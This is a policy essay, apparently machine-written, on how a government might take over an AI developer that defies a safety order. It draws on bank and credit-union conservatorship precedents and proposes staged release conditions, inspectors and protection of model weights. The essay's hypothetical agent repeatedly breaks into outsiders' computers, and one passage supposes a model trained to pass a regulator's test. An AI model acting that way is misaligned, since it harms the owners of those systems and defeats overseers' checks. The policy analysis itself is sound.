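Municipal was profitable at the time, with earnings of $2.9 million in the previous quarter. Its capital was 7.59% of its assets, enough to count as well capitalized, according to American Banker's *Another bad day at Municipal Credit Union*. But its books may have been too optimistic. Within weeks the conservator recorded a quarterly loss of $125 million, which reduced the ratio to 3.41%, according to Filson's *588,000 Members About to Lose Their Credit Union*. Filson criticized the takeover and worried about what the conservator would do next. At either ratio, Municipal still had more assets than debts.

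The conservatorship lasted two years and nine months, and members could use their accounts throughout. Kyle Markland, who became chief executive during that time, told American Banker that "we were not conserved because of balance-sheet issues." He credited good results in audits and examinations for the early release. Municipal left conservatorship with a new board, stricter internal controls and more than $4 billion in assets. Regulators close or merge most credit unions they place in conservatorship, and none had emerged in the previous six years.

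The case of Franklin Savings, a Kansas savings and loan association, is more disputed. Federal regulators seized it in February 1990 for being in an unsafe condition, although its owners said it met every capital requirement. After an 18-day trial, Saffels (1990), in *Franklin Savings Ass'n v. Director of the Office of Thrift Supervision*, found no hint of fraud, called the case essentially a dispute over accounting and ruled for Franklin. An appeals court reversed the ruling the next year. The Department of Justice's *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, a brief defending the seizure, emphasizes that about 35% of Franklin's assets were junk bonds and derivatives and that regulators expected losses above $300 million. Regulators can therefore seize an institution that looks solvent, but in this case they did so largely because they expected it to lose money.

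Regulators still use the power. In May 2026 the NCUA took over a Mississippi credit union with about $162 million in assets, citing "unsafe and unsound practices", according to Orrick's *NCUA places federal credit union into conservatorship* (2026). News 12 reported that New York officials took over a much smaller credit union, for postal workers in Yonkers, partly because it had failed to comply with their orders. Its condition had also been declining for years.

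The owners of a seized firm often insist that it was sound and that officials had another motive. After New York seized Signature Bank in 2023, one of its directors, the former congressman Barney Frank, said that regulators wanted to send a message against cryptocurrency. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulators denied this. An AI developer that had criticized the president would surely make a similar accusation.

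### What a conservator of an AI developer would need

A conservator would first need a statute. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized it. A law for AI could borrow two of the grounds for taking over a bank, willful violation and concealment, which are fairly easy to prove. An "unsafe condition" would be too vague a ground in an industry without settled standards. A judge should also have to approve the takeover in advance, since officials would by then have had weeks to gather evidence of defiance.

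The statute would have to give an AI conservator a different duty from that of a bank's conservator, who must put the bank in a "sound and solvent condition" and preserve its assets. The example firm is already solvent, and a conservator with that duty might decide to preserve the firm's value by restarting a product that earns $40 million a day. An AI conservator's first duty should be to carry out the safety order, and preserving the firm's value should come second.

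The conservator would depend heavily on the staff. The government could find experienced managers, but few people outside the firm would understand how its models work, and many of those inside might leave in protest, as OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023. Engineers often hold much of their wealth in company shares, which could lose value on the day of the takeover. If the conservator paid 200 essential engineers $5 million each to stay for a year, the firm would spend $1 billion of its own money, or 25 days of the agent's earnings. That would probably keep most of the engineers who cared about the money, but not those loyal to the founder.

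The conservator would need to protect the weights from the first hour, since an employee planning to leave might copy them. Unnecessary access should be canceled before the takeover is announced, and this requires confidential help from someone who runs the firm's security.

The government is also a risk, because a conservator would control one of the world's most capable models and officials might want to use it for surveillance or weapons. The Pentagon has already tried to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on such uses. The law should therefore forbid the conservator from giving any agency new access to the models or weakening existing safeguards, and should let employees report violations directly to the judge.

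The owners would almost certainly demand compensation, as Franklin's owners did without success. According to the Department of Justice, the courts reasoned that anyone who buys an insured savings association knows that regulators may seize it for unsafe practices, so its owners never had a full right to keep the government out. The department's brief contrasts this with the railroad, laundry and coal mine that the government seized in wartime, whose owners had a right to compensation because they had accepted no such condition.

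An AI developer without a license or federal insurance is much more like the laundry. Congress could try to change that by making a license, or some benefit such as federal land for data centers, conditional on accepting a possible conservatorship. That would work better with future investors than with people who bought their shares before the law passed.

The government's other defense would be that nobody has a property right to run software that breaks into other people's computers. This is a strong answer to a claim for the agent's lost earnings, which would come to $3.6 billion over 90 days. It is a weaker answer to a claim over the rest of the business, which the conservator would also control. The conservator could reduce that part of the claim by leaving the firm's safe products alone and keeping their profits in the firm.

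Conservatorship therefore makes sense only when the firm has defied a court and contempt sanctions have failed to make it comply. A government that could not make the firm switch off one product might also struggle to run the whole company, especially if the staff sided with the founder.

### Conditions for release

Officials should write down the conditions for ending an intervention when they begin it. According to the NCUA, a conservatorship can end with the credit union returned to its members, merged or liquidated. An AI law should aim to return a dangerous developer to its owners, because merging it with a rival would combine two frontier laboratories, and liquidating it could mean selling the model weights.

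Each condition for reopening should be something the firm can achieve and an outsider can check. "The agent is safe" meets neither requirement. Officials also need to check whether the firm has dealt with the cause, as the NRC did when it rejected the first restart plan for Peach Bottom. Independent testers should judge the results, because the firm wants to reopen and the officials who closed it may want to prove they were right.

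The product can then return in stages, much as approved organizations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. For the example firm's agent, the stages might be:

| What the firm may do | What it must show first |
|---|---|
| Run the agent on isolated computers | It has declared every copy, and an inspector holds part of the key to the weights |
| Sell it to 1% of customers, for listed systems only | Testers have failed to make it break in during 20,000 varied attempts |
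| Sell it to all customers, for listed systems only | 30 days without an intrusion, and no overdue repairs |
| Restore its other permissions | Another 30 days without an intrusion, and a new round of tests |
| Operate without inspectors | 60 days of full use without an intrusion |

The last stage, when the product returns to full use, is the most informative, and inspectors who leave as soon as it begins will miss it. The agent originally caused an intrusion about every 20 days. At 1% of normal use, an agent that was no safer than before would cause one only about every 2,000 days, so a month without an intrusion is almost no evidence that the repair worked, though running at that level can reveal faults in the new controls. At full use, the unrepaired agent would get through 60 days without an intrusion only about 5% of the time.

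Officials may still lift an order too early, because the firm and its customers will press them to. Targets for closing cases add to the pressure. American Banker reported that the NCUA aims to resolve troubled credit unions within an average of 24 months. A similar target for AI could tempt a supervisor to accept a test that the firm had trained its model to pass. The supervisor should publish the test results before lifting the order, so that other experts can object.

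The opposite mistake, keeping an intervention in place too long, is harder to notice because nobody sees the benefits a safe product would have provided. Some bank orders last for years. The OCC ended a 2022 order against Bank of America only in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship 17 years after the government took them over. For several of those years the Treasury collected most of their profits, which gave it a reason to keep control. A government that found a developer's models useful might be just as reluctant to end its intervention.

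An AI law could counter this by requiring officials, rather than the firm, to go to court. Once independent testers certified that the firm had met a stage's conditions, that stage's restrictions would lapse after 14 days unless officials persuaded a judge that the certificate was wrong. Officials could add a condition only if they had learned something new, such as a second fault in the agent. If the agent entered another outsider's computer after its release, the firm would have to go back to selling it for listed systems only, and the 60 days would start again.
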